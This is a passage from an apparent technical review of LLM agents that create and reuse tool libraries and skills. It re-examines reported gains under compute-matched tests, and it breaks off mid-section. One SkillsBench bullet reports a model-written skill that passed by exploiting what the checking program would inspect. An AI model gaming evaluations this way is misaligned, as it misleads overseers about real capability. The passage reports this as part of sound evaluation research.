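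Above all, one library is a single sample of what a method produces. It can be excellent because the method is good or because that run was lucky. To find out which, a team has to build several libraries from scratch, in shuffled orders, and compare them with repeat runs that use no library. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robots that accumulate a library, includes repeat runs of this kind. In 276 cases where a robot without the library had failed completely twice, a third run without it achieved at least partial success 22.5% of the time, while a run with the library did so 32.5% of the time. The library therefore accounts for only 10 of those 32.5 percentage points.

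## Whether created tools are reused and explain the gains

A system that writes and stores tools can outperform one that doesn't even if it never reuses a tool, because it usually also makes more attempts at each problem or uses more computation per attempt, and either can raise its score. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere checked for this in two systems, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, whose developers had credited the systems' gains to a growing library.

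### TroVE: fifteen attempts at each question

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, had CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, answer questions about maths, tables and images by writing Python programs. The library starts empty and the questions arrive one at a time. For each question, the system takes these steps:

1. The model writes 15 programs. Five ignore the library, five create a new function and call it, and five import a function from the library.
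2. The software runs all 15 and drops those that crash.
3. It picks the answer that the most programs agree on. In a tie, the program with the fewest operations wins.
4. If the winning program contains a new function, the function goes into the library.

TroVE periodically deletes functions with fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} n$ uses, where $n$ is the number of questions so far. That threshold is 1.15 after 200 questions and 2 after 10,000, so two uses are enough to keep a function through the first 10,000 questions. TroVE uses agreement among the programs in place of an answer key.

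On the MATH competition problems, TroVE scored 20%, compared with 12% for a baseline that wrote programs without a library. Wang and colleagues also ran TroVE with GPT-4 and reported four-point leads over CRAFT on algebra and table problems. However, they took CRAFT's scores from the CRAFT paper, which lists the same figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the stronger model may explain those leads.

TroVE's programs were also easier for people to check, a benefit that doesn't depend on the programs' accuracy. Six people checked programs for 100 table questions. They took 17.5 seconds per program with TroVE and judged 87% correctly, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% with the baseline.

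### LEGO-Prover: a library of proved lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks formal mathematics. Its library holds lemmas, which are small proved statements. A lemma doesn't run like a Python function, but it should save work in the same way, since a larger proof can cite it instead of proving it again.

The system has two parts, a prover and an evolver, that run in parallel. The prover starts from a proof in ordinary English, splits it into steps and lists lemmas that would help. It then retrieves similar lemmas from the library and writes the formal proof. The evolver tries to prove the lemmas the prover listed and rewrites stored ones in more general forms. Isabelle checks every lemma before the system stores it, so the stored lemmas are correct, though some may not be useful.

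With ChatGPT as the model and up to 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover proved 50.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from school competitions and similar sources. The best earlier system had proved 45.5%. Its own library grew to 22,532 lemmas. In an ablation on the 244 validation problems, LEGO-Prover proved 50.4% within 50 attempts with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about eight problems. But the version without the library also lacked the evolver, so it used much less computation.

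### Counting reuse

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined how the two systems used their libraries. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions. LEGO-Prover's public logs cover 495 successful proofs, and the prompts that led to those proofs contained 1,233 different lemmas. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. A looser search that matched only lemma names found six reused once.

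*LEGO-Prover* had reported that, for about an eighth of the solved validation problems, the proof contained a copy of a retrieved lemma. The two findings are compatible because nearly all of those lemmas appeared in only one proof.

TroVE's logs were not public, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran the system again on the same 3,201 MATH questions. It finished with 15 functions, and for four of the seven subjects it had none. Correct solutions reused only two of the functions. A test for perfect squares was reused once and a test for prime numbers twice. (The count leaves out stored import statements such as `import math`, which the model could have written from memory.)

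This also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that TroVE is robust to the order of tasks. Accuracy hardly changed when they shuffled the questions, but a system that almost never reuses a function would give the same result. One of their three test sets was algebra, where the rerun stored no functions.

### Taking reuse away

Direct counts of reuse miss some kinds of help, since the model might learn from a stored lemma as a worked example, or the evolver might build one lemma from another. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also ran both systems with reuse switched off.

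A test of TroVE dropped the prompts that import functions but kept the total at 15 programs, of which eight did not use the library and seven created a function. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four MATH subjects, from the best of five runs, as in the original TroVE paper.

| | Counting | Geometry | Intermediate algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as published | 14 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
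| TroVE, as published | 26 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| TroVE, rerun | 24 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| TroVE without reuse | 25 | 5 | 15 | 31 |

Without reuse, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, and in two of them the average improvement over five runs was statistically significant. Importing functions seems to have wasted attempts that the model could have used to write new programs.

One test of LEGO-Prover gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. Because the evolver kept running, this test isolates the effect of sharing better than the original ablation did. In each of two trials, the version without sharing solved one problem fewer than the full system. But the test covered only 12 problems, and a library has little chance to help over so few.

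### Why extra attempts can look like a benefit of tools

Suppose a model's programs give the right answer 30% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. Someone adds a library that is completely useless, so each program still has a 30% chance of being right. The baseline makes one attempt and scores 30%. The system with the library makes 15 attempts and takes the most common answer. The right answer wins whenever at least two programs produce it, which happens with probability

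$$1 - 0.7^{15} - 15 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{14} \approx 0.96.$$

The useless library appears to add 66 percentage points, but the baseline would also score 96% with 15 attempts. In practice, voting helps less because attempts often give the same wrong answer.

In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) compared TroVE with a baseline under a compute-matched setup, in which each method may use the same number of attempts or the same amount of computation. With 15 attempts, the baseline scored 24% on MATH, up from the published 12% and higher than the 22% that TroVE reached in their rerun. With one attempt, the baseline scored 14%, close to the published score, so they think the original paper gave it only one attempt.

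They also found a mistake in TroVE's code. The paper describes one vote among all 15 programs. The code instead held a separate vote within each group of five and then a final vote among the three winners. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the three groups produce these answers:

| Group | Answers | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the library | 12, 12, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |
| Create a function | 12, 12, 12, 12, 5 | 12 |
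| Import a function | 12, 12, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

Eight of the 15 programs give the correct answer, 12, but the wrong answer, 9, is chosen because it wins in two of the three groups. A single vote across all 15 programs would have chosen 12. With this corrected, TroVE's score rose from 22% to 25%.

| Attempts per question | Baseline (%) | TroVE, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 19 |
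| 6 | 21 | 22 |
| 9 | 23 | 24 |
| 12 | 23 | 25 |
| 15 | 24 | 25 |

TroVE's published lead of eight points thus shrinks to one point, which is not statistically significant over five runs. TroVE is slightly ahead in every row, so a small advantage may be real, but it probably comes from using three different prompts. TroVE produced an average of 5.5 different answers per question, compared with 4.8 for the baseline, which gives the right answer more chances to appear. The importing prompts contributed least, as they were the only ones to find the right answer for 4% of the questions, compared with 8% for the prompts that create a function. TroVE also took 148 hours to run, compared with 84 for the baseline, so a comparison matched on time would favour the baseline more.

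On three sets of table questions, the baseline with 15 attempts scored within a point of TroVE's published score on one, four points higher on another and three points lower on the third. These comparisons are rough because the baseline ran only once on each set, while TroVE's published scores are its best of five runs with the faulty vote.

### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), ran LEGO-Prover with three newer models. The models copied stored lemmas into their proofs. GPT-4o-mini, for example, did so in 13 of 189 successful proofs. But no model used the same lemma word for word in two proofs.

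The team also measured looser reuse by calculating how much of a lemma's text appeared in a proof. Single proofs contained more text from retrieved lemmas than from lemmas the prover had never seen, so the prover did draw on the retrieved ones. But the difference disappeared when the team looked for lemmas whose text appeared, at least in part, in two or more proofs.

They compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that translates the English proof directly into Isabelle. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with the two GPT-4o models, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, a reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of problems proved, averaged over three runs.

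| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover does better than Draft-Sketch-Prove with every model except GPT-4o-mini, but at the same cost it is never clearly ahead. The smallest samples contain only about 12 problems, so single rows are weak evidence. A fair objection to the last column is that LEGO-Prover got only 3 to 17 attempts per problem, which gave its library little time to grow. The team therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, to bring its spending up to LEGO-Prover's, and it still did as well or better.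 With o3-mini, the team ran out of money before the spending matched.

LEGO-Prover's published score of 50.0% was hard to reproduce. OpenAI had retired the versions of ChatGPT used to obtain it, and with GPT-4o-mini, a newer and generally stronger model, the system scored about half as high.

### Was there anything to reuse?

A system can't show that it reuses tools if its tasks have nothing in common. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues themselves suspected that its questions are too varied and that Python's standard packages already cover the steps the questions share. TroVE's function for testing whether a number is prime fits that explanation, since the SymPy package already has one.

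Another reply is that the models were too weak to write general functions or to notice when an existing one would help. This explanation is plausible for TroVE, because both re-examinations used only CodeLlama-7B. It is less convincing for LEGO-Prover, where GPT-4o and o3-mini didn't reuse lemmas either, although both are much weaker than current models.

The best evidence for these replies comes from *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its tasks, a model must write a program in Lean, another proof checker, and prove that the program meets its specification. Such proofs need many facts about ordinary list and string operations that Lean's standard libraries don't cover well. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro first solved 3,835 tasks. It then built a library by rewriting the solutions in a more general form, keeping each function together with the theorems about it, and merging overlapping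 ones. A function or theorem could enter the library only if something similar appeared in at least three tasks. The finished library had 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems, and it did not change during testing.

Three models then attempted 281 new tasks, with 1,800 seconds for each. The average success rate was 63.0% without a library, 73.0% with the general library and 78.5% when the team added a smaller library built from similar tasks. Of the 661 successful solutions in the last condition, 117 used a stored function by its full name and 173 used a stored theorem. These are all cases of reuse across tasks, because the library came from other tasks. One stored function, which finds the largest number in a list, came from a problem about chairs in a waiting room and later helped with a proof about overlapping intervals. GLM 5.2 finished that proof in 213 seconds with the library but ran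 out of time without it.

The ablation tests whether any relevant example would have helped as much. On 100 tasks, GLM 5.2 solved 69% without a library, 72% when it could search the original solutions and 85% with the finished library. With a library that collected all the functions and theorems without merging them, it solved 65%, less than with no library.

Still, the time limit doesn't account for the cost of building the four libraries involved, which was about $632. Spread over the 843 test runs (281 tasks with three models), that is 75 cents per run, nearly as much as a run with GLM 5.2 and about ten times as much as one with DeepSeek. This cost per run falls as the libraries are used for more tasks. The paper doesn't show what the baseline would have achieved with the same money.

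Reuse also looks common in some other recent work, but the counts need care:

- Lu and colleagues, whose system writes tools for science problems, report that 71% of its tools on one test set and 35% on another had at least two uses. In their published algorithm, a new tool starts with a count of one. The count also goes up when the system writes a near duplicate and throws it away, which is a failure to reuse.
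- *LAGO* (2026) reports that its agents took 79% to 86% of their building blocks from a library, but notes that this measures how often they retrieved something and not whether it helped.
- In the robot experiments of *SEAR*, Claude Opus imported 202 different stored skills a total of 660 times, while the other models used between 26 and 126 each. Even so, most of what the libraries held was never used.

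*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, concludes that reuse lowers the cost of adapting to new tasks more reliably than it raises success. In one system, success on one task fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 to 90 source tasks.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to count reuse directly, by recording which later tasks called each stored tool and whether those tasks succeeded. To find out whether the calls mattered, the tester can then stop tools from passing between tasks and change nothing else. The original LEGO-Prover ablation removed too much to show this.

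The systems being compared must also use the same amount of computation, but the winner can depend on whether the tester measures attempts, tokens, money or running time, as TroVE's 148 hours show. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of such evaluations, adds that comparing finished libraries doesn't measure what it would take to build a new one for someone with only a short list of tasks. The tester should therefore report the resources used to build the library separately and state how many tasks they are spread over.

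Finally, the tasks need shared structure that the tester knows in advance. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) propose generating tasks from a known library, so that the tester knows which functions a system should have found. Adding unrelated tasks would provide a control, since any gain on those must come from something other than tool reuse.

Zhang and colleagues came close to such a test with real software. They deleted the human-written supporting theorems from Lean projects and had VeriBase build replacements from 183 of the projects' proof tasks. On 100 other tasks, GLM 5.2 proved 62% with no supporting theorems, 81% with the replacements and 84% with the originals.

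## Whether models write correct tools and improve them by revision

VeriBase could rely on its stored functions because Lean had checked the theorems about them. Most created tools are ordinary Python code that nobody has proved correct, so their quality depends on testing. Many of the experiments so far measured only whether created tools helped a system solve more tasks, but an agent can solve a task with a faulty tool or fail with a good one. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 test the tools themselves.

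### Tool-Genesis: from a description to a working server

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, gave each model a plain-language description of what a set of tools should do. The model had to design the schemas and then write an MCP server that offers the tools. The descriptions came from 86 existing servers with 508 tools, for anything from file management to weather forecasts. The team tested the results at four levels:

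1. The server starts and returns a list of tools that software can read.
2. The schemas match those of the original server. The team measures this with an F1 score.
3. The tools pass unit tests that the model never saw. A strict version of this score covers boundary cases and invalid inputs.
4. An agent completes tasks with the tools. The same small model, Qwen3-14B, uses every set of tools, another model judges its answers, and the team scales its success rate by what it achieves with the original tools.

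Each cell below gives two percentages. The first comes from a single pass, and the second from a loop of up to ten steps in which the model could run its code, read the errors and fix them.

| Model | Server runs | Schema match | Strict tests passed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9 → 94.1 | 68.8 → 86.7 | 16.1 → 24.6 | 37.2 → 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.8 → 75.6 | 67.5 → 69.1 | 12.9 → 14.5 | 33.0 → 43.3 |
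| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 → 97.7 | 11.6 → 91.2 | 3.7 → 25.5 | 10.3 → 58.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 37.2 → 97.6 | 34.2 → 89.8 | 8.7 → 23.5 | 21.5 → 58.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 → 97.1 | 32.0 → 72.2 | 10.8 → 21.2 | 28.7 → 47.2 |

(The paper's discussion gives different values for some of these scores, such as 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's strict tests. The figures here come from its main table.)

In a single pass, most failures occur because the server doesn't start. Repair nearly eliminates these failures for most of the models, and the scores at every later level rise. But the tools that run are still mostly wrong by the strict standard. If a server that doesn't run passes no tests, dividing the strict score by the share of servers that run gives the strict score among running servers. For Gemini 3 Flash this is 26% both before and after repair, for Kimi K2 23% and 24%, and for GPT-5.1 21% and 26%. So most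 of the improvement came from getting more servers to start rather than from making the running ones more correct. As with CREATOR, error messages don't expose wrong results. The servers that started only after repair may also have been harder to get right, which would hide some improvement in correctness.

Task success is much higher than the strict test scores because ordinary tasks seldom involve boundary cases or invalid inputs. People who use a tool for months will eventually encounter these cases, so the strict score matters more for judging reliability than for a benchmark of typical requests.

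Level 4 is also one of the few direct comparisons between created and supplied tools. With repair, GPT-5.1's tools gave the agent about 60% of the success it had with the originals. The comparison probably makes created tools look somewhat worse than they are, because a language model wrote the tasks from the original schemas and many of the expected outputs are recordings of what the original servers returned. A sensible tool can therefore lose points for having a different design. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better.

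### EvolveTool-Bench: testing a growing library

*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tests what happens to a tool library over a series of related tasks. Each of its nine sessions has 11 tasks: three can be solved with the tools supplied at the start, two need new tools, two are variants that invite the agent to reuse a tool, one requires combining tools, one repeats earlier work to check that nothing has broken, and two contain difficult edge cases. Many of the tasks use file formats invented for the benchmark, so a model can't know them from training.

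Every created tool gets a quality score, the average of four parts that each run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{TQS} = \tfrac{1}{4}(C + R + G + Q).$$

$C$ is the share of hidden unit tests that the tool passes, $R$ the share of hostile inputs it handles, and $G$ the share of new inputs for which it returns valid output. $Q$ covers code quality, including documentation and error handling. A separate "library health" score covers the tool collection, including reuse, duplication and unused tools.

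| System and model | Tasks completed (%) | Tools created | Library health (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tools, Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.7 | 0 | 41.4 | 0.518 |
| EvoSkill (written advice only), Sonnet 4 | 68.2 | 0 | 41.4 | 0.520 |
| New tools without testing, Sonnet 4 | 67.7 | 3 | 38.3 | 0.519 |
| ARISE, Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 22 | 51.7 | 0.603 |
| No new tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | 0 | 40.1 | 0.516 |
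| ARISE, Haiku 4.5 | 65.2 | 13 | 51.2 | 0.612 |

ARISE writes Python tools, tests them in a sandbox, including with hostile inputs, and keeps only those that pass. Its tools still had an average quality score of about 0.34, below the benchmark's threshold of 0.5 for acceptable quality. A tidy, well-documented function that failed every test would score 0.25. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that correctness was the weakest of the score's four parts, because the hidden tests caught defects that the tools' own tests had missed.

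This finding is more useful than the ranking. With 99 tasks per configuration, a completion rate near 66% has a standard error of almost five points, about as large as the gap between the best and worst systems. The paper includes no significance tests. Creating tools brought no visible gain in completed tasks.

ARISE ranks first on library health and on the overall score, but the overall score is biased towards systems that have a library. Tool quality makes up 20% of the overall score, and a system that creates no tools appears to get zero for it. That alone accounts for 0.068 ($0.20 \times 0.34$) of ARISE's 0.085 lead over the version of Sonnet 4 without new tools. The reuse rate has a similar problem. ARISE with Sonnet 4 scored 70.4%, but the systems that created nothing scored 48.1%, so much of this "reuse" can't be reuse of created tools. Kaliyev also built ARISE, so the results should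 ideally be replicated by someone else, although the paper does report that ARISE completed the fewest tasks.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

As in UCT, a model that writes its own tests can repeat its misunderstanding in them. In the earlier question about working days in England, a model that forgets the substitute holiday on 28 December will write a function that returns 37. If it also works out the expected value itself, its test will check for 37 and the function will pass.

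Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 functions and 40 of them are right. Someone else's tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, so 6 wrong functions pass, and 40 of the 46 accepted functions, or 87%, are right. Now suppose the model writes the tests itself, and half of the 60 wrong functions come from a misreading that the tests share. All 30 of those pass. The tests still catch 90% of the other 30, so 3 more pass. The library then holds 73 functions that passed all their tests, but only 40 of them, or 55%, are right.

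Tests that a model writes for its own tools catch crashes, typing errors and slips that it didn't repeat in the test. They can't show that the model understood the task. Checking that requires expected answers from another source, such as a person, an existing program or a record of past cases. A second model can help if it works from the original request, but it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first.

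### SkillsBench: skills by people and skills by models

Experiments on revision have been larger for agent skills than for tools. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads before a task. Because a skill is not a callable tool, these experiments are only indirect evidence about tools. An agent can ignore or misread instructions, and a developer can test them only by having an agent follow them, whereas a function does the same thing each time it runs and can be tested by calling it. The experiments are still partly relevant because they also test whether a model can write something useful for later work and then improve it.

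In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, engineering and natural science, each with skills written by people and a program that checks the result. They tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software. The human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

That average is probably higher than a user would see, because the maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also argue that the skills fit their tasks too closely. For example, three skills for a task about finding days with floods together give the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of the tasks with the skills written for them, 38.4% when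 it had to search for skills among 34,000 public ones that did not include those, and 35.4% with no skills.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues had models write the skills. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with that skill. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills by the model | Skills by people |
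|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The models' own skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, the team read the records of a few runs with especially large differences:

- With Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 runs never opened the skill or mentioned it.
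- With Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the run. In a task about exporting a 3D scene, the model had already produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but it had instructions not to solve the task, and the run ended before it delivered anything.
- Some skills contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan used millimetres and converted the units, and the agent followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against exactly this assumption.
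- The clearest success was a kind of cheating. The model had written the skill inside the environment where the test would run, and the skill listed the faulty components and the elements that the checking program would look at.

These causes don't fully explain the loss. A skill that the agent never opens shouldn't change the pass rate, so unopened skills can't account for the 11-point drops with Codex and Gemini CLI. A few runs are missing, and if they count as failures, they explain up to three points of Gemini's loss. The checking program for the 3D scan changed ten days after the runs and now also accepts the millimetre reading.

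Earlier results showed a smaller loss or none. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites an earlier version of SkillsBench as finding no average benefit from self-generated skills. Another paper quotes scores from that version of 32.0% with self-generated skills and 29.9% without skills. The separation into two sessions came later, so part of the larger loss may be due to the new procedure.

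In their own tests on investment tasks, Bek and colleagues found that skills written by the agents themselves raised the average score by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and roughly doubled the number of tokens. The agents opened their skills in 97.7% of these runs, so a failure to open them can't explain the small gain. Human-made packages raised the score by 16.2 points. These packages included tested programs that the agents otherwise lacked, which makes this result more relevant to tools than the others. On the simplest portfolio problem, agents scored 0.25 without a package, 0.24 with their own instructions and 0.72 with the human-made package.

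### Thirty rewrites without feedback

A poor first draft would matter less if the model could improve it by revising it. In November 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, starting with good skills written by experts. Six models each rewrote the skills thirty times in a row. In each round, the model saw the current text, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the skill. It saw no tasks, test results or judgements from anyone. The same model then used the rewritten skill.

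On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. All six models ended with lower pass rates, by 10 to 23 points.

The team's explanation is that each rewrite pulls the text towards what the model would have written anyway. To measure this, they had every model write ten skills from the topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as a paragraph, a list entry or a block of code, and had a language model count how many of the ten contained each item's content. Items found in none of the ten are knowledge that the expert supplied and the model rarely produces, such as an unusual parameter or an exception to a rule. After thirty rounds, 23.1% of these items survived intact, compared with 84.2% of the items found in all ten.

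The team then tested whether this loss caused the decline by putting lost items back into the final versions. They restored either only the items that none of the ten self-written skills contained or only the other lost items. The table shows average scores in per cent on LogicBench, which contains logic questions, and MedCalc-Bench, which contains medical calculations.

| | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
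|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's skill | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Lost items that the model also writes itself, restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Lost items that only the expert wrote, restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the expert's own items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. The two groups may differ in length, but length is unlikely to be the main reason, because adding the rest of the lost text to the expert's items recovered only 1.3 more points. With everything restored, the score was still 4.4 points short, possibly because the text around the items had been rewritten.

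For the other two benchmarks, the team also measured scores without any skill. The rewritten skills did no better than using no skill on LogicBench and slightly worse on MedCalc-Bench, where models without a skill scored 81.1%.

The explanation also suggests a way to make a skill more useful without rewriting it. Guo and colleagues marked the items that none of the ten self-written skills contained and added a note asking the agent to follow them exactly. The pass rate on SkillsBench rose by 4.8 points on average. Gains ranged from 1.1 points (one task out of 87) to 12.6, so the size of the effect for any one model is uncertain.

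This experiment changed only the skills' instructions and left their scripts alone, so it doesn't show what happens when a model keeps rewriting a function. The danger looks similar, since a rewrite could remove a strange constant or special case that an expert may have added for a reason. Code has the advantage that a saved test for the special case will fail once a rewrite removes it.

### Skill∞: revision against test results

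A month earlier, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had reported the opposite outcome. Their system revises skills too, but it runs them. For each task it begins with a generic skill that contains no specialist knowledge, and then repeats these steps:

1. An agent tries practice tasks with the current skill, and a program checks the results.
2. An optimising agent reads the records of the runs and looks for the cause of each failure.
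3. It writes one or two changed versions, each with a prediction of what will improve and what result would prove the change wrong.
4. The system scores the new versions on validation tasks, and a separate reviewer rejects changes that are empty or unusable or that the agent never loads.
5. The optimising agent chooses a version and decides whether to continue, within a limit of four new versions per skill.

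The optimising agent follows its own skill, which the team had already improved with the same procedure. With GPT-6 Luna, the finished skills reached a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for the human-written skills, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% for skills the model wrote in a single attempt. When the optimising agent used the original version of its own skill, the pass rate was 55.9%.

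On one task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the generic skill failed every time. The practice run showed that all 60 single parts were correct but that a combined part was off from the original shape by a distance of 103, where the test allowed 0.0002. The agent concluded that its code had ignored the position of nested groups. It wrote an export script that accounted for them and added it to the skill, which then passed all five test runs. An instruction to "improve the skill" could hardly have helped it find this mistake.

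The optimising agent's feedback included the test results, the records of each run, and the source code of the practice tests and the reference solutions. So the system still relied on human knowledge, but it took that knowledge from the tests and solutions instead of from a human-written skill.

The practice tasks came from SkillEvolver, an earlier system in the same comparison. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, describe them as variants of the SkillsBench tasks, with different file names and data and sometimes a different subject, but the same form of test and type of output. The final test used the original tasks, so the test cases were separate from the practice cases, but each skill was tested on the same kind of task as in practice. Tao and colleagues don't say clearly where the validation tasks came from, which matters because the system chose between versions by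 their validation scores. The people who wrote skills by hand had no such practice, and were meant to write for a whole class of problems.

Skill∞'s lead over human-written skills also varies by field. It scored 92% on the five mathematics tasks, compared with 40% for the human-written skills, and without those tasks its overall lead would shrink from 4.3 points to about one. It scored lower than the human-written skills in cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%), natural science (57.1% against 67.1%) and finance (26.7% against 37.8%). The ranking of such systems also depends on the model. SkillEvolver scored 13 points higher than the human-written skills with Claude Opus 4.6 in its own paper, but two points lower in Tao and colleagues' comparison.

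### Which feedback makes revision help

Revision helps when the feedback adds information the model didn't already have. A request to look again adds none, and the thirty rewrites show that it can do harm. An error message shows that the code doesn't run, which was enough to get nearly all of the servers in Tool-Genesis started. A failed test with a known answer also exposes code that runs but is wrong. If the test reports the size of the error, as in the 3D export, it can point to the cause.

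In the SkillEvolver experiments, one revision based on real test results raised the pass rate from 48.2% to 56.9% and added 8% to the cost. After writing a first version of a skill, the system had four fresh agents use it on the practice task, compared the runs that passed with those that failed, and corrected the skill.

A rival method had access to the same practice tasks but revised its skills using other models' grades and analyses of trial runs. It reached 33.9%, hardly more than the 29.9% without a skill. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, which used a newer model, the same two methods were closer, at 54.5% and 48.0%. The two methods differ in more than their feedback, so the gap is only a rough measure of the value of tests, but the same method scored higher in both papers.

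The feedback also has to be relevant to the task. Liu and colleagues had agents adapt the skills they had found by trying them on the target task. This recovered much of the lost performance when the skills were already relevant, but much less when they weren't.

Correct feedback from too few cases can still make a skill worse. In one SkillEvolver task, the agent had to fill in a court form, but the practice variant was a medical form. From the medical form, the agent learned to leave a field empty unless the description mentioned it, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" when the description doesn't mention them. The agent had passed all four trials without the skill, and it failed all five with it. The second revision used the same medical form, which reinforced the rule. In another task, detecting fraudulent invoices, the second revision targeted a failure that the first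 had already fixed, and the pass rate fell from 60% to 40%.

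## Training one model to write tools and use them

Revision against test results corrects one tool or skill at a time, but the model that wrote it stays the same and may repeat the mistake in the next one. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SMITH, a reinforcement learning method that trains one small model both to write tools and to call them.

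In systems such as LATM and CRAFT, one model writes tools for another, and neither learns from the outcome. Suppose the writer describes a tool's parameter only as "the input". The tool user guesses the format and the call fails, but the writer doesn't learn to describe the next parameter better. If a model is rewarded only when its tools can be called successfully, training favors clearer schemas. In the earlier notation, SMITH changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it writes a better tool set $T$.

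### Build tasks and use tasks

Each training batch contains equal numbers of two kinds of task. In a build task, the model reads four questions with their answers and writes a Python function with a matching schema. An evaluating model, which sees the schema but not the code, then uses the tool to answer 16 hidden questions. An answer counts only if it came through a successful tool call, because otherwise a useless tool could earn a reward whenever the evaluator worked out the answer by itself.

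In a use task, the model receives one question and the schemas of three tools. One tool suits the question, and the other two are distractors written for other kinds of question. The tools come from a pool that the model fills during training. Any tool that answered at least one hidden question can enter the pool, and once a task type has 20 tools, each new one replaces the worst.

The build reward adds two parts:

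$$r_{\text{build}} = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{eval}}, \qquad r_{\text{eval}} = \frac{\text{hidden questions answered correctly with the tool}}{16}.$$

The format reward $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.5 if the function and schema agree on the name and parameters, and 0 otherwise. A separate reward comes from a judge, a larger language model that reads the code and schema and gives an overall score $s$ between 0 and 1:

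$$r_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the code has a syntax error,} \\ 0.5\,s & \text{if the function and schema disagree,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Use tasks reward a correct answer, and more so if the model reaches it quickly. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\rho$ for the share of the five permitted turns that the model used,

$$r_{\text{correct}} = 2c\,\eta(\rho), \qquad \eta(\rho) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.6\rho & \text{if } \rho \leq 0.5, \\ \max\big(0.3,\; 2.8(1-\rho)^2\big) & \text{if } \rho > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

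A correct answer is therefore worth 1.76 after one turn, 1.52 after two, 0.90 after three, and 0.60 after four or five.

Suppose each of the four examples asks for the least common multiple of two numbers, and the hidden questions involve three or four numbers. The table shows scores for one invented tool and two variants of it.

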